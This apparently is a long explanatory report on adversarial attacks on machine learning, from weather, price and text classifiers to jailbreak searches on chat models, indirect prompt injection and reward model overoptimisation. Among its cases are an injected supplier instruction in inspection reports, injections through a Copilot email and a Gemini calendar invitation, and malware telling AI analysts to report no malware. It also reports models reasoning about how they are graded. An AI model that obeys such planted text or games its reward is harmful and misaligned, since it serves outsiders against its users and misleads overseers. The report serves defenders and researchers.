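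The attacker in these tests needed access to the plant's network at a point where they could change messages between the control computers and the control room. Authenticating the sensor signals would block this attack, but many industrial devices are decades old and do not support authentication. Even a sophisticated detector is therefore a poor substitute for protecting the readings it uses.

### Inventing and hiding extreme weather

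Weather forecasts combine data from many countries, which makes them much harder to protect in this way. Traditional forecasting simulates the physics of the atmosphere on a supercomputer. Learned models instead predict the weather from past records, in minutes on a single computer.

In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked Google's GenCast, which they describe as the leading learned model at the time. GenCast represents the weather as a grid covering the globe, which in the version they used had 65,160 points and more than five million values, including temperature, wind and pressure. The model predicts the state of the grid 12 hours ahead from two successive states, and repeats this to forecast further ahead. It makes each prediction by starting with random noise and removing it in 40 steps. Different noise produces different forecasts,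 and comparing them shows how uncertain the outlook is.

The attacker adds small changes *δ* to the two starting states *X*:

$$\min_{\delta} \; A\left(f(X^t + \delta^t, \; X^{t-1} + \delta^{t-1})\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{mean}(\delta_v) = 0, \;\; \text{sd}(\delta_v) \leq \varepsilon_v$$

The function *f* is the forecast, and *A* measures how far that forecast is from the one the attacker wants, such as a gale over London. For each weather variable *v*, the attacker's changes must average zero over the globe, and their standard deviation must stay below a limit.

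Computing gradients through all 40 steps for each prediction would take far too much computation. Earlier attacks on similar models approximated the process with a single step. Imgrund and colleagues used two steps, one with a lot of noise and one with little, which approximated it more closely. They also repeated the optimisation 50 times with fresh noise so that the attack would not depend on one favourable random start.

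They picked 100 cities at random from the 1,000 most populous urban areas, with a random date in 2022 for each, and tried to create forecasts of extreme wind, heat and rain two days ahead. "Extreme" meant roughly a once-in-a-century departure from the seasonal norm. They limited the noise to 0.25% of the standard deviation of the usual error in the grid's values. On average, about 0.08% was enough to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% was enough for extreme rain. At the full 0.25%, the attack added 30.7 metres per second to the forecast wind, 24.6°C to the temperature or 221 millimetres to 12 hours of rain.

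Imgrund and colleagues describe their attack on weather forecasts as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. But in the experiments the attack changed values across the whole forecast grid, and the percentage describes the size of the added noise. The satellite comparison is an estimate based on the roughly 100 satellites that supply data. An average satellite should account for more than 1% of the observation error, and the team set its noise limit well below that.

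The attack could also hide real events. The team altered the data from two and a half days before the peak of each of three disasters:

- **Cyclone Amphan, 2020.** The forecast rain disappeared from the target region. The forecast had the storm weaken over the sea, which looked plausible.
- **The European heat wave of 2006.** The heat vanished, even from areas next to the target region. But the forecast now gave summer temperatures of 5 to 10°C around the North Sea, which a meteorologist would surely question.
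- **Hurricane Katrina, 2005.** The forecast track moved away from New Orleans to a landfall that the attacker had chosen.

The team tested whether a forecasting centre could detect the tampering by checking for an increase in total noise. They assumed that the centre knew the normal level exactly, which no real centre does. Even so, the test detected only 3.07% of the attacks on wind, 2.96% on temperature and 0.20% on rain. This is strong evidence that the test is ineffective, but a centre might still be able to detect an attack by recognising the pattern of the changes or noticing that one satellite disagreed slightly with the rest.

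### What the weather attack assumes

The attacker knew GenCast completely. Such knowledge is more plausible here than with a bank's or a power company's model, because developers have published many of the leading weather models. If developers stopped publishing them, attackers would struggle to learn by trial and error. Imgrund and colleagues calculate that 1,000 queries to a system that forecasts every 12 hours would take about 500 days.

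A more doubtful assumption is that the attacker could change the grid directly. Forecasting centres produce the grid by data assimilation, which combines raw observations from satellites, weather stations, balloons, ships and aircraft with the previous short-range forecast. An attacker who controls a satellite can change only that satellite's readings. They would have to find false readings that produce the right pattern on the grid after assimilation, which is the same inverse feature-mapping problem that malware writers face. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their tight limit on the noise makes the attack realistic anyway. The limit restricts how much an attacker can change, but it doesn't show that they could produce one exact pattern. Newer models that forecast directly from raw observations would remove this obstacle.

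Forecasts are also updated constantly, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until people acted on it. A forecasting centre can compare the learned forecast with a traditional one. Imgrund and colleagues object that checking only the alarming forecasts would miss a storm that an attacker had hidden, and that a disagreement would not prove an attack, because the learned model may be right. If the centre ran both models every time, a disagreement would still give forecasters a reason to look more closely.

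In *Forecasting Fails* (December 2025), Arif, Chen and colleagues attacked another model, FourCastNet. This attack also relied on full knowledge of the model and changed its starting grid. FourCastNet's developers had found that random noise hardly affected its average forecast. Arif and colleagues instead calculated changes that made a 24-hour temperature forecast resemble the weather expected after 120 hours.

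They could restrict the changes to temperature alone, or to temperature over South America. They also penalised sharp differences between neighbouring points, because otherwise a visible patch appeared on the map. A regional change is closer to what someone could attempt by tampering with local weather stations, though it too would have to survive assimilation.

### Manipulated prices and flexible factories

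A badly wrong forecast does not always lead to a bad decision. In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (July 2026), Kortmann and Cramer studied factories that save money by shifting production to hours when electricity is cheap, a practice called demand response. A neural network predicted Germany's hourly electricity prices for the next day from forecasts of demand and of wind and solar power, along with the previous day's prices. Scheduling software then set how much power to use each hour, within the limits of the machinery and storage tanks.

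The attacker knew the price model completely and altered its inputs in one of two ways. The first attack made the price forecast as wrong as possible. The second turned the day's prices upside down around their average, *μ*, and exaggerated the differences:

$$\hat{y} = \mu - 3(y - \mu)$$

If the model originally predicts prices of €40, €60 and €80, the attacker tries to make it predict €120, €60 and €0, so that the factory buys the most power when it is actually expensive.

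The first attack produced price errors two to three times as large but did much less harm. It tended to move all the prices up or down together, for example to €10, €30 and €50, so the cheapest hour remained the cheapest. A factory that needs a fixed amount of energy each day would keep the same schedule.

The upside-down attack had these effects on four electrolysis plants in November 2024. The attack size is the largest permitted change to an input, in standard deviations:

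| Plant | Normal savings | Lost at size 0.1 | Lost at size 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlor-alkali | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

Under an attack of size 0.1, every plant kept more than 90% of its savings. At size 0.5, the aluminium plant would have done better to run at a constant rate. Kortmann and Cramer consider 0.1 the largest change an attacker could make unnoticed, but they chose this limit by looking at graphs of the altered inputs. Automatic checks might catch smaller changes, and a busy operator might miss larger ones. The attack simply aimed to reverse the prices and otherwise ignored the factory's scheduling problem, so a better-designed attack could cost more. The results for the four plants come from simulations of a single month. In a separate simulation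 of a generic flexible factory across 2024, an attack of size 0.5 wiped out nearly all the savings in winter months but not in summer.

### From a wrong forecast to physical damage

Each badly scheduled hour adds a little to a factory's costs, but in a power grid the harm can begin abruptly because supply and demand have to match at every moment. With a reserve of 3%, an operator can absorb a forecast that is 2% too low, but one that is 11% too low may leave some customers without power. Forecast error alone is therefore a poor measure of risk. An engineer also has to work out how the false forecast changes the schedule and how that schedule affects the equipment.

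Load shedding disconnects some customers to prevent a wider collapse, and does not itself damage the grid. Other safeguards disconnect lines and generators before they overheat. A false forecast could wreck a transformer only if these safeguards also failed. None of the forecasting experiments tested for such a failure, and all of them used simulations or historical data.

An attack on an anomaly detector can come closer to causing physical damage, because it accompanies real interference with pumps or valves. The interference is what could burst a pipe, and the false readings can give the intruder more time to carry it out. Gauges and automatic cut-offs that do not rely on the same network limit what can happen in that time.

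The harm from an attack on a weather forecast depends on how people respond. A false storm warning could lead a city to evacuate needlessly, and a forecast altered to hide a storm could leave people in its path. A forecasting centre can reduce this risk by having meteorologists compare several models and recent observations before they issue or withdraw a warning.

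## Text classifiers and language models, from 2016 to 2026

An attacker can shift a temperature reading by a hundredth of a degree, but can only change a sentence by whole letters or words. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with a learned list of numbers called an embedding. The attacker can compute the gradient with respect to these numbers, but a small step along it almost always ends between embeddings, at a point that matches no token. The attacker therefore has to find a real token in roughly the right direction, and the gradient may not be accurate that far away.

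In *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Their method replaced words one at a time, using the gradient to choose each new word from a 10,000-word dictionary, until the network's classification changed. Changing about 9 words in an average review of 71 words made the network misclassify all 2,000 reviews in its training set. The method did not check what the new words meant, so a person might also have classified the altered reviews differently.

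### Ranking substitutions by gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used gradients to rank all possible substitutions. They represented each character as a row of zeros with a single one. Replacing character *a* with character *b* changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1, so the loss *J* should rise by about

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

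Running the model once forward and once backward gives this estimate for every possible replacement of every character. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols allows 13,800 single substitutions, and an attacker without gradients would have to test each one. To combine several changes, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and extends them.

The target classifier read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. HotFlip, limited to changing 10% of the characters, made it choose a wrong topic with at least 90% confidence in more than 90% of cases. When the required confidence was 50%, HotFlip changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. People could still read the altered articles, and their median accuracy fell only from 87.49% to 85.71%.

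Adversarial training reduced the attack success rate from 98.16% to 69.32%. It also reduced the classifier's error rate on ordinary text from 8.27% to 7.65%, whereas it had made malware detectors less accurate on ordinary files.

HotFlip was much less successful with whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to be close in meaning to the old one and the same part of speech. One or two replacements could fool a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly. Some of these were damning reviews in which the attack replaced "good" or "nice" with a stronger word of praise.

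### Searching for synonyms

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, needs no gradients. The attacker sends texts to the classifier and sees its confidence in each label. TextFooler first deletes each word in turn and records how much the confidence in the correct label falls, which shows which words matter most. Starting with the most important word, it then takes these steps:

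1. It collects up to 50 candidates from a set of embeddings designed to place synonyms close together.
2. It discards candidates that are a different part of speech.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and discards those that make the sentence too different from the original, according to a separate model that measures similarity.
4. If any candidate changes the classifier's answer, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar. Otherwise it picks the one that lowers the confidence most and moves on to the next word.

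The main target was BERT, a language model from Google that researchers had adapted to many classification tasks:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| Detecting fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |

TextFooler's success depended on which words it replaced. On short film reviews, it reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but only to 68.3% when it picked the words at random. The altered texts transferred poorly to other models, which still classified 75% to 90% of the altered long film reviews correctly, depending on which model was attacked and which was tested. A propagandist would want to make fake articles look real, but Jin and colleagues found this much harder than making real articles look fake, so the fake-news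 result overstates the danger.

### The dispute over meaning

A classifier should change its answer if replacing words turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one. To check for this, Jin and colleagues asked people to label 100 short, altered film reviews, and 92% of the labels matched those of the originals. People also judged the altered sentences very similar to the originals.

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, asked raters whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They objected to asking whether the texts were similar, because two long texts that differ by a few words look similar even if the meaning has changed. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and an earlier synonym attack 2.70, both below the 4 that stands for "agree". In one film review, TextFooler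 had replaced "riveting" with "baffling".

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's limits to match people's judgments and added a grammar check, which reduced the attack's success rate from over 80% to under 20%. Some of the remaining successes were hard to dispute, such as one in which changing "film" to "films" made BERT label a negative review as positive.

An even harsher estimate came from Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They showed people individual replacements with the surrounding words. Only 24% of TextFooler's replacements were rated above "somewhat agree" for preserving the meaning. An altered text usually contains several replacements, and Hauser and colleagues counted it as valid only if all of them were. If *q* is the share of valid replacements and *p*(*i*) the share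 of texts with *i* replacements, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_i p(i)\, q^i$$

If each replacement has a 24% chance of being valid (*q* = 0.24), a text with two replacements has a 6% chance of being valid, and a text with three has a 1.4% chance. On this basis, 96% to 99% of the successful attacks by TextFooler and three similar methods did not preserve the meaning. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) attributes this partly to attacks that take synonyms from a dictionary without considering which sense of the word the sentence uses.

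But a change in a review's meaning need not change whether it is positive or negative. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label reviews altered by nine attacks. They correctly labelled 88.78% of the original reviews and 71.86% of the altered ones. For reviews altered by TextFooler, the figure was 85.9%, which was not significantly worse than for the originals, but for two other attacks it was only 55.4%, little better than guessing. Participants also thought that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial reviews.

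The early success rates were therefore too high, but classifiers do have the weakness. The awkward wording matters more when a person will read the text. A fraudster's email must still persuade its recipient after it passes the filter, whereas awkward wording is no obstacle in a document that only software will read.

### Adding a sentence

Attackers can also add text without changing the original, as spammers did with innocent words. *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) tested models that answer questions by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. One question was which city Nikola Tesla moved to in 1880, and the paragraph gave the answer, Prague. Jia and Liang added the sentence "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881." This sentence closely resembles the question, but it is about a different person and year, so the right answer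 is still Prague.

To make such sentences, software changed names, numbers and adjectives in the question, generated a fake answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement. Paid workers then corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The attack tried up to five sentences for each question and used the one that produced the model's worst answer.

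Jia and Liang scored answers by F1, which here measures word overlap with the correct answer. Their attack lowered the average across 16 published models from 75.4% to 36.4%. When the attack could add any ten words, grammatical or not, the average across four models fell to 6.7%. People's F1 fell from 92.6% to 79.5% with the worst of the grammatical sentences, but only to 89.2% with one chosen at random. Much of the larger drop came from ordinary mistakes, because a person who answers five versions of a question has five chances to make one.

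Unlike image classifiers, which react to changes that should not matter, the reading models missed important changes, such as a different name. They had learned to look for a sentence with the same words as the question, which is usually enough on an ordinary test.

Retraining one model on similar sentences raised its score under attack from 34.8% to 70.4%. When Jia and Liang then put the new sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and used different false answers, the score fell to 39.2%. The model had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and the false answers used in training. The models of 2017 are obsolete, but adversarial training had the same limitation with the malware detectors and Go programs described earlier.

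### Phrases that work on any input

Jia and Liang needed a new sentence for each question. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a single short phrase, called a universal trigger, that would cause the same error on almost any text. If *t* is an ordinary text, *s* the phrase and *ỹ* the wrong answer that the attacker wants, the search solves

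$$\min_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[L(\tilde{y}, f(s; t))\right]$$

The attack searches for a phrase by ranking replacement words by gradient, as HotFlip does, but it averages the gradients over a batch of texts. An attacker needs the model's parameters to find the phrase, but anyone can then copy and use it without technical knowledge.

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers, which are words that cause a model to make errors when added to a text. One three-word trigger, placed before positive film reviews, reduced a classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. In another task, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another. Adding a single negative word made one model label 99.43% of the sentences that did follow as contradictions. The attack exploited a flaw in the training data, where some words were strong clues to the answer regardless of the rest of the sentence.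 Models trained on the same data tend to learn the same clues, which helps explain why the triggers also worked on models not used in the search. The largest average fall in accuracy on sentences that did follow, about 90 percentage points, was in one of those models.

### Chat models, from 2023

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but early users found that they could sometimes talk a model out of refusing. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, asked whether automated attacks could do the same. At first, it seemed that they could not. The better of two existing attacks made GPT-2, an older model without safety training, produce chosen offensive words in up to 84% of cases, but it succeeded in at most 8% of cases against Vicuna, a chat model trained to avoid such output.

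Carlini and colleagues then tested the attacks on cases where brute force had already found an adversarial input, and the attacks still failed to find one. The low success rates therefore reflected weak attacks and were little evidence that the models were safe. Chat models that also accepted images, whose pixels can be changed gradually, were easy to attack. Carlini and colleagues predicted that better searches over text might work just as well.

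In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published an attack that uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, as HotFlip does, then tests a random selection of them on the model and keeps the best. The tests are needed because replacing a token is too large a change for gradients alone to predict its effect accurately. Testing every possible sequence is impossible, since 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences.

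Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, measured how well the attacks transferred between models. Attacks found by searching on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, succeeded against those models 79% and 96% of the time. Against three other models, they succeeded 70%, 12% and 4% of the time. Jain and colleagues also report that such attacks transferred to commercial services, including ChatGPT.

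Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested 13 open models and found that triggers transferred inconsistently between them. Models safety-trained only on examples of good answers refused many unsafe requests but were highly susceptible to the attack. Models trained by preference optimisation, which compares better and worse answers, were extremely hard to attack even when the search targeted them directly. This is encouraging, but Carlini and colleagues' experiment shows why the failure of one search method does not prove that a model is safe.

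A limit on the number of changed words means little for a chat model, because usually nobody inspects what a user types into it. Jain and colleagues propose limiting the attacker's computation instead. The search they studied used 513,000 model evaluations, and they estimate that such attacks need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers. A defence that multiplies the computation needed can therefore be useful even if it does not stop every attack.

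### Indirect prompt injection

In those attacks, the person who types the input wants the model to misbehave. Indirect prompt injection may be a greater danger to a company that uses a language model as an agent to read files and take actions for its staff. In this attack, an outsider places text where the model will read it while working for a user, and the model treats the text as an instruction.

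Suppose a plant manager asks an agent to read 30 inspection reports and order replacements for worn parts. A supplier has added a line to one report asking any AI system that reads it to place all orders with that supplier. The manager never sees the line. If the agent complies, it uses the manager's authority to serve the supplier.

An injection like this fits the definition of an adversarial example, and an engineer can measure its attack success rate in the usual way. It also resembles the attack in Jia and Liang's experiment, because in both cases an added sentence changes the model's behaviour when it should not.

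However, a classical adversarial example makes a model misclassify its input, whereas in an injection the model may interpret every word correctly and err only about whose instructions to follow. An attacker can therefore write an injection in plain language, without gradients or knowledge of the model's parameters. The model receives the manager's request and the supplier's report as one sequence of tokens, and must infer from context which parts carry authority. Ignoring every instruction in a document would not solve the problem, since users often ask an agent to follow a manual or answer the questions in an email.

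Ordinary wording also makes injections hard to filter. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. The filter worked extremely well against unreadable strings generated by an automated search, but poorly against attacks in readable language.

In February 2026, Anthropic published detailed injection rates for its model Claude Opus 4.6. VentureBeat reports these figures from the company's system card, a document that describes a model's tests:

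| Setting | Attempts | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | not needed |
| Agent that operates a computer screen | 1 | 17.8% | not given |
| Agent that operates a computer screen | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |

If each attempt on the screen-operating agent had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight attempts. Reaching that rate took 200, so the attempts were not independent. Some attacks or tasks were probably much harder than others, and every attempt failed in about a fifth of the cases. An attacker who can place text on many web pages may get hundreds of tries, so the risk to such an agent is much higher than the single-attempt rate.

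The difference between the two settings also shows that an attack success rate depends on the whole system, not just its model. A rate of zero does not mean that no attack exists. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Its overall resistance to attacks on agents was broadly similar to that of the company's other recent models. TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) that OpenAI found few failures in GPT-5.6 when attacks came directly through the chat, but more when they came through tools or outside content. Agents used in companies mostly read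 outside content.

### Training against another model's score

A model can also face adversarial inputs when nobody is attacking it. Developers often train a language model with the help of a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict how much they would like a new one. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. If *r*(*y*) is the true quality of an answer *y* and *e*(*y*) is the reward model's error, training solves

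$$\max_{y} \; \left[r(y) + e(y)\right]$$

The sum is large when the answer is good, but also when the reward model overrates it. Training therefore searches for the reward model's errors as an attacker would, although the developer only wants better answers. The reward model's average accuracy is again a poor guide to how well it withstands this search.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They then optimised answers against a smaller model and checked them with the large one. The smaller model's scores kept rising, while the large model's rose at first and then fell.

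One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the true score closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here *d* measures how far the selection moves the answers from what the language model would normally produce, and *α* and *β* depend on the reward model. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, choosing the best of 16 answers gives a true score of 0.90. Choosing the best of 150 gives the maximum true score, 1.00. Choosing the best of 10,000 lowers the true score to 0.81, although the reward model's score is highest there.

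Larger reward models and more training data delayed the decline and made it less severe. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning against the reward model produced a similar rise and fall.

One remedy is to train several reward models and trust an answer only if all of them rate it highly. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that this almost eliminated the decline when they chose the best of many answers. But Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that some errors remained because all the reward models shared them. Reward models that differed from the start of training shared fewer errors than those that differed only in the final stage. Adversarial examples transfer between classifiers for a similar reason, since classifiers also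 share errors.

Language models can now also reason about how their work will be graded or rewarded. OpenAI calls this "verbalized metagaming" when a model does it in writing, and the GPT-6 Astra card has a section on it. A developer who uses one model to score another therefore has to test the scoring model on answers optimised to score highly, and have people check a sample of the answers it rates highest.

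## What malicious actors have done, and the case for hardening models

Researchers have fooled almost every kind of model described so far. An organisation deciding how much to spend on protection also needs to know how often criminals do the same. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced three levels of evidence for an attack technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test of a realistic system, and "realized" if a malicious actor has used it in a real incident, whether or not it succeeded.

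By this standard, the attacks on heart monitors, loan models, power grids and weather forecasts are feasible. Researchers carried them out in simulations, in laboratories or on stored data. The evidence is stronger for security software and language models.

### Tests of real products

MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (2026) classifies 47 of cases 1 to 65 as exercises and 18 as incidents. An exercise may be a company's test of its own product or an uninvited test by an outsider.

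Kaspersky, a maker of antivirus software, tested one of its own malware detectors in 2021. The software computes a file's features on the customer's computer and sends them to a model on the company's servers. Kaspersky's researchers had no access to the model's parameters, but they knew the features, which was enough to get most of their altered malware past the detector. In 2020, a Microsoft team tried to disrupt one of the company's internal cloud services by combining adversarial inputs with ordinary break-in methods, such as using a valid account.

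Outsiders carried out the attacks on Cylance and Proofpoint as tests. In another outside test, in 2020, Berkeley researchers queried online translation services and trained a copy on the translations. They then used the copy to make adversarial sentences that caused Google Translate and Systran to change chosen words, drop sentences or produce vulgar text.

Many of the newer exercises use prompt injection against language-model agents. In 2025, Aim Labs found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data, even if the recipient never opened the message. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and MITRE reports no evidence that anyone exploited it. The same year, researchers at SafeBreach hid instructions in a calendar invitation. When a user asked Google's Gemini about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation, and the user's next reply could trigger actions such as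 operating the windows, boiler or lights in a connected home.

### Documented malicious use

Most of the 18 incidents involve something other than evasion, such as stolen passwords, corrupted software packages or malware that calls on a language model. In six of them, someone designed or sold inputs meant to mislead a finished model:

| Incident | What the attackers did | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
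| Shanghai tax office, from 2018 | Fed false camera images to a face check | Report by Ant Group's security team | $77 million in fraudulent income |
| California unemployment benefits, 2020–2021 | Wore the same wig in a fake licence photo and a selfie | Criminal conviction | At least $3.4 million paid out |
| Phishing pages, 2022 | Altered company logos | Logs of a commercial detector | Fooled one model, but other parts of the system caught the pages |
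| ProKYC, 2024 | Sold software that fakes identity documents and selfie videos | A security company found the tool on sale | Number of successful frauds unknown |
| Storm-2139, 2024 | Bypassed the safeguards of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service | Microsoft's investigation and lawsuit | Customers generated prohibited content, including sexual images of celebrities |
| "Skynet" malware, 2025 | Hid an instruction telling AI analysts to report no malware | A copy of the file on a public scanning service | Failed on the models that Check Point tested |

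Only Storm-2139 and Skynet targeted models that do not process images. Storm-2139 clearly succeeded, but its members also used stolen customer credentials and changed what the service could do, so some of the success may have come from altering settings rather than misleading a model. Skynet looked unfinished, since it collected files from the victim's computer but only displayed them on the screen.

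In 2020, McAfee noticed a sudden increase in one kind of ransomware on VirusTotal, a service where people share suspicious files. Someone had used a program that rewrites code to turn a single file into many variants, some of which could not run. MITRE classes this as poisoning because security companies train models on such files, but nobody has identified the person responsible or their purpose.

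ATLAS started in 2020 and omits spam, the largest body of malicious evasion. It also misses small-scale manipulation that nobody reports publicly. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. About 17% had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only five described an attack on the machine learning itself. Three of the five described evasion. One mentioned job seekers gaming a recruitment system, and two mentioned image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, which they doubted were deliberate.

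Elsewhere in the survey, a respondent described users who posted different comments to find out which ones triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned. This is a manual black-box attack on a text classifier.

### The sceptics' case

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that research has focused on attacks that criminals do not use. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, and found no incidents involving adversarial examples or gradients.

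They then obtained data from a security company whose detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. Most of these pages were simply unlike anything in the training data. The researchers also published screenshots of 100 evasive pages, whose makers had used simple tricks, some of them decades old. These are the pages with altered logos that MITRE lists as an incident.

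Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. However, the third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. Query counts don't include the time an expert spends on an attack. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave costs in money, and none of those three included human labour.

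Real products are also harder to attack than single models. Facebook's spam defence has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop attacks that need many queries. The system does not respond immediately, so a spammer cannot easily tell which message failed or why.

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a second survey, which asked 271 practitioners what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box evasion, but 34.6% described one open to black-box evasion. The answers depend on what practitioners know about their own systems, and an intruder may find routes they have overlooked.

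Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) conclude in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that most companies have no immediate need for hardened models. They argue that an attacker with enough access for a white-box attack usually has an easier way to do the same damage. For example, someone who can secretly edit a hospital's scans could change the patient's written record instead, and a malware author can buy a standard tool that disguises a program's contents. They rate black-box evasion as realistic, but their ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement.

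For intrusion detection, elShehaby and Matrawy similarly consider most defences against gradient attacks expensive for what they achieve.

### How well the replies hold up

One reply is that evasion can cause large losses even when the method is crude. A wig and a fake licence were enough to obtain millions of dollars. Nasr and colleagues also point out that attackers could replace gradients with fuzzing, which means making random changes and keeping the ones that work best.

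Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) support this reply in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. From their experience with full access to AI systems with millions of users, they concluded that crude attacks were more likely than calculated adversarial examples and just as hard to stop. They add that existing defences offer no guarantee against the attacks most likely in practice. The reply is therefore a good reason to protect a model, but not to train it only on small, gradient-based changes.

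Another reply is that successful attacks may go unnoticed, because a detector raises no alarm when it wrongly accepts a file. The phishing study could easily have missed such attacks, since it examined only pages for which the detector's result was uncertain. A page that the detector confidently classified as harmless would never have reached the experts.

Companies may also be badly prepared to detect attacks. Interviews with 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020) found that practitioners lacked the tools to detect and respond to attacks on their models. Grosse and colleagues asked in 2023 how likely practitioners were to notice an attack, but could not use the answers because they clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale. Poor detection could explain why there are few reports, but so could a small number of attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues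 answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" when they ask whether real attackers compute gradients.

The third reply is that AI agents may make skilled attacks easier to carry out. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who work at Anthropic, analysed 832 accounts linked to AI-enabled cyber operations. They report patterns that challenge the usual assumption that more technically sophisticated attackers are more dangerous. MITRE also lists LAMEHUG, malware that Ukrainian authorities reported in 2025 and attributed to a Russian state-backed group. The malware uses a language model to write new commands on each infected computer, which may make it harder to recognise.

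Both examples involve AI-assisted hacking, but neither they nor any of the 18 incidents in ATLAS show an agent designing inputs to fool a classifier. Still, an agent that can write and test code could do much of the work that the contest teams did by hand. The sceptics' argument depends on how much effort that work takes, so such agents could quickly weaken it.

### Three hundred tries

An attacker does not need a method that usually works. Suppose each altered version of a malicious file has a chance *q* of passing a detector. If the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* versions passes is

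$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

With *q* at 1%, 300 tries succeed 95% of the time, the same odds as for the robot with a 1% chance of falling at each of 300 steps. A detector that stops 99% of altered files will therefore probably fail against a patient attacker. Hardening that makes each try ten times less likely to succeed, and a limit on the number of tries, have these effects:

| Chance per try | 20 tries | 300 tries | 3,000 tries |
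|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 26% | 95% |

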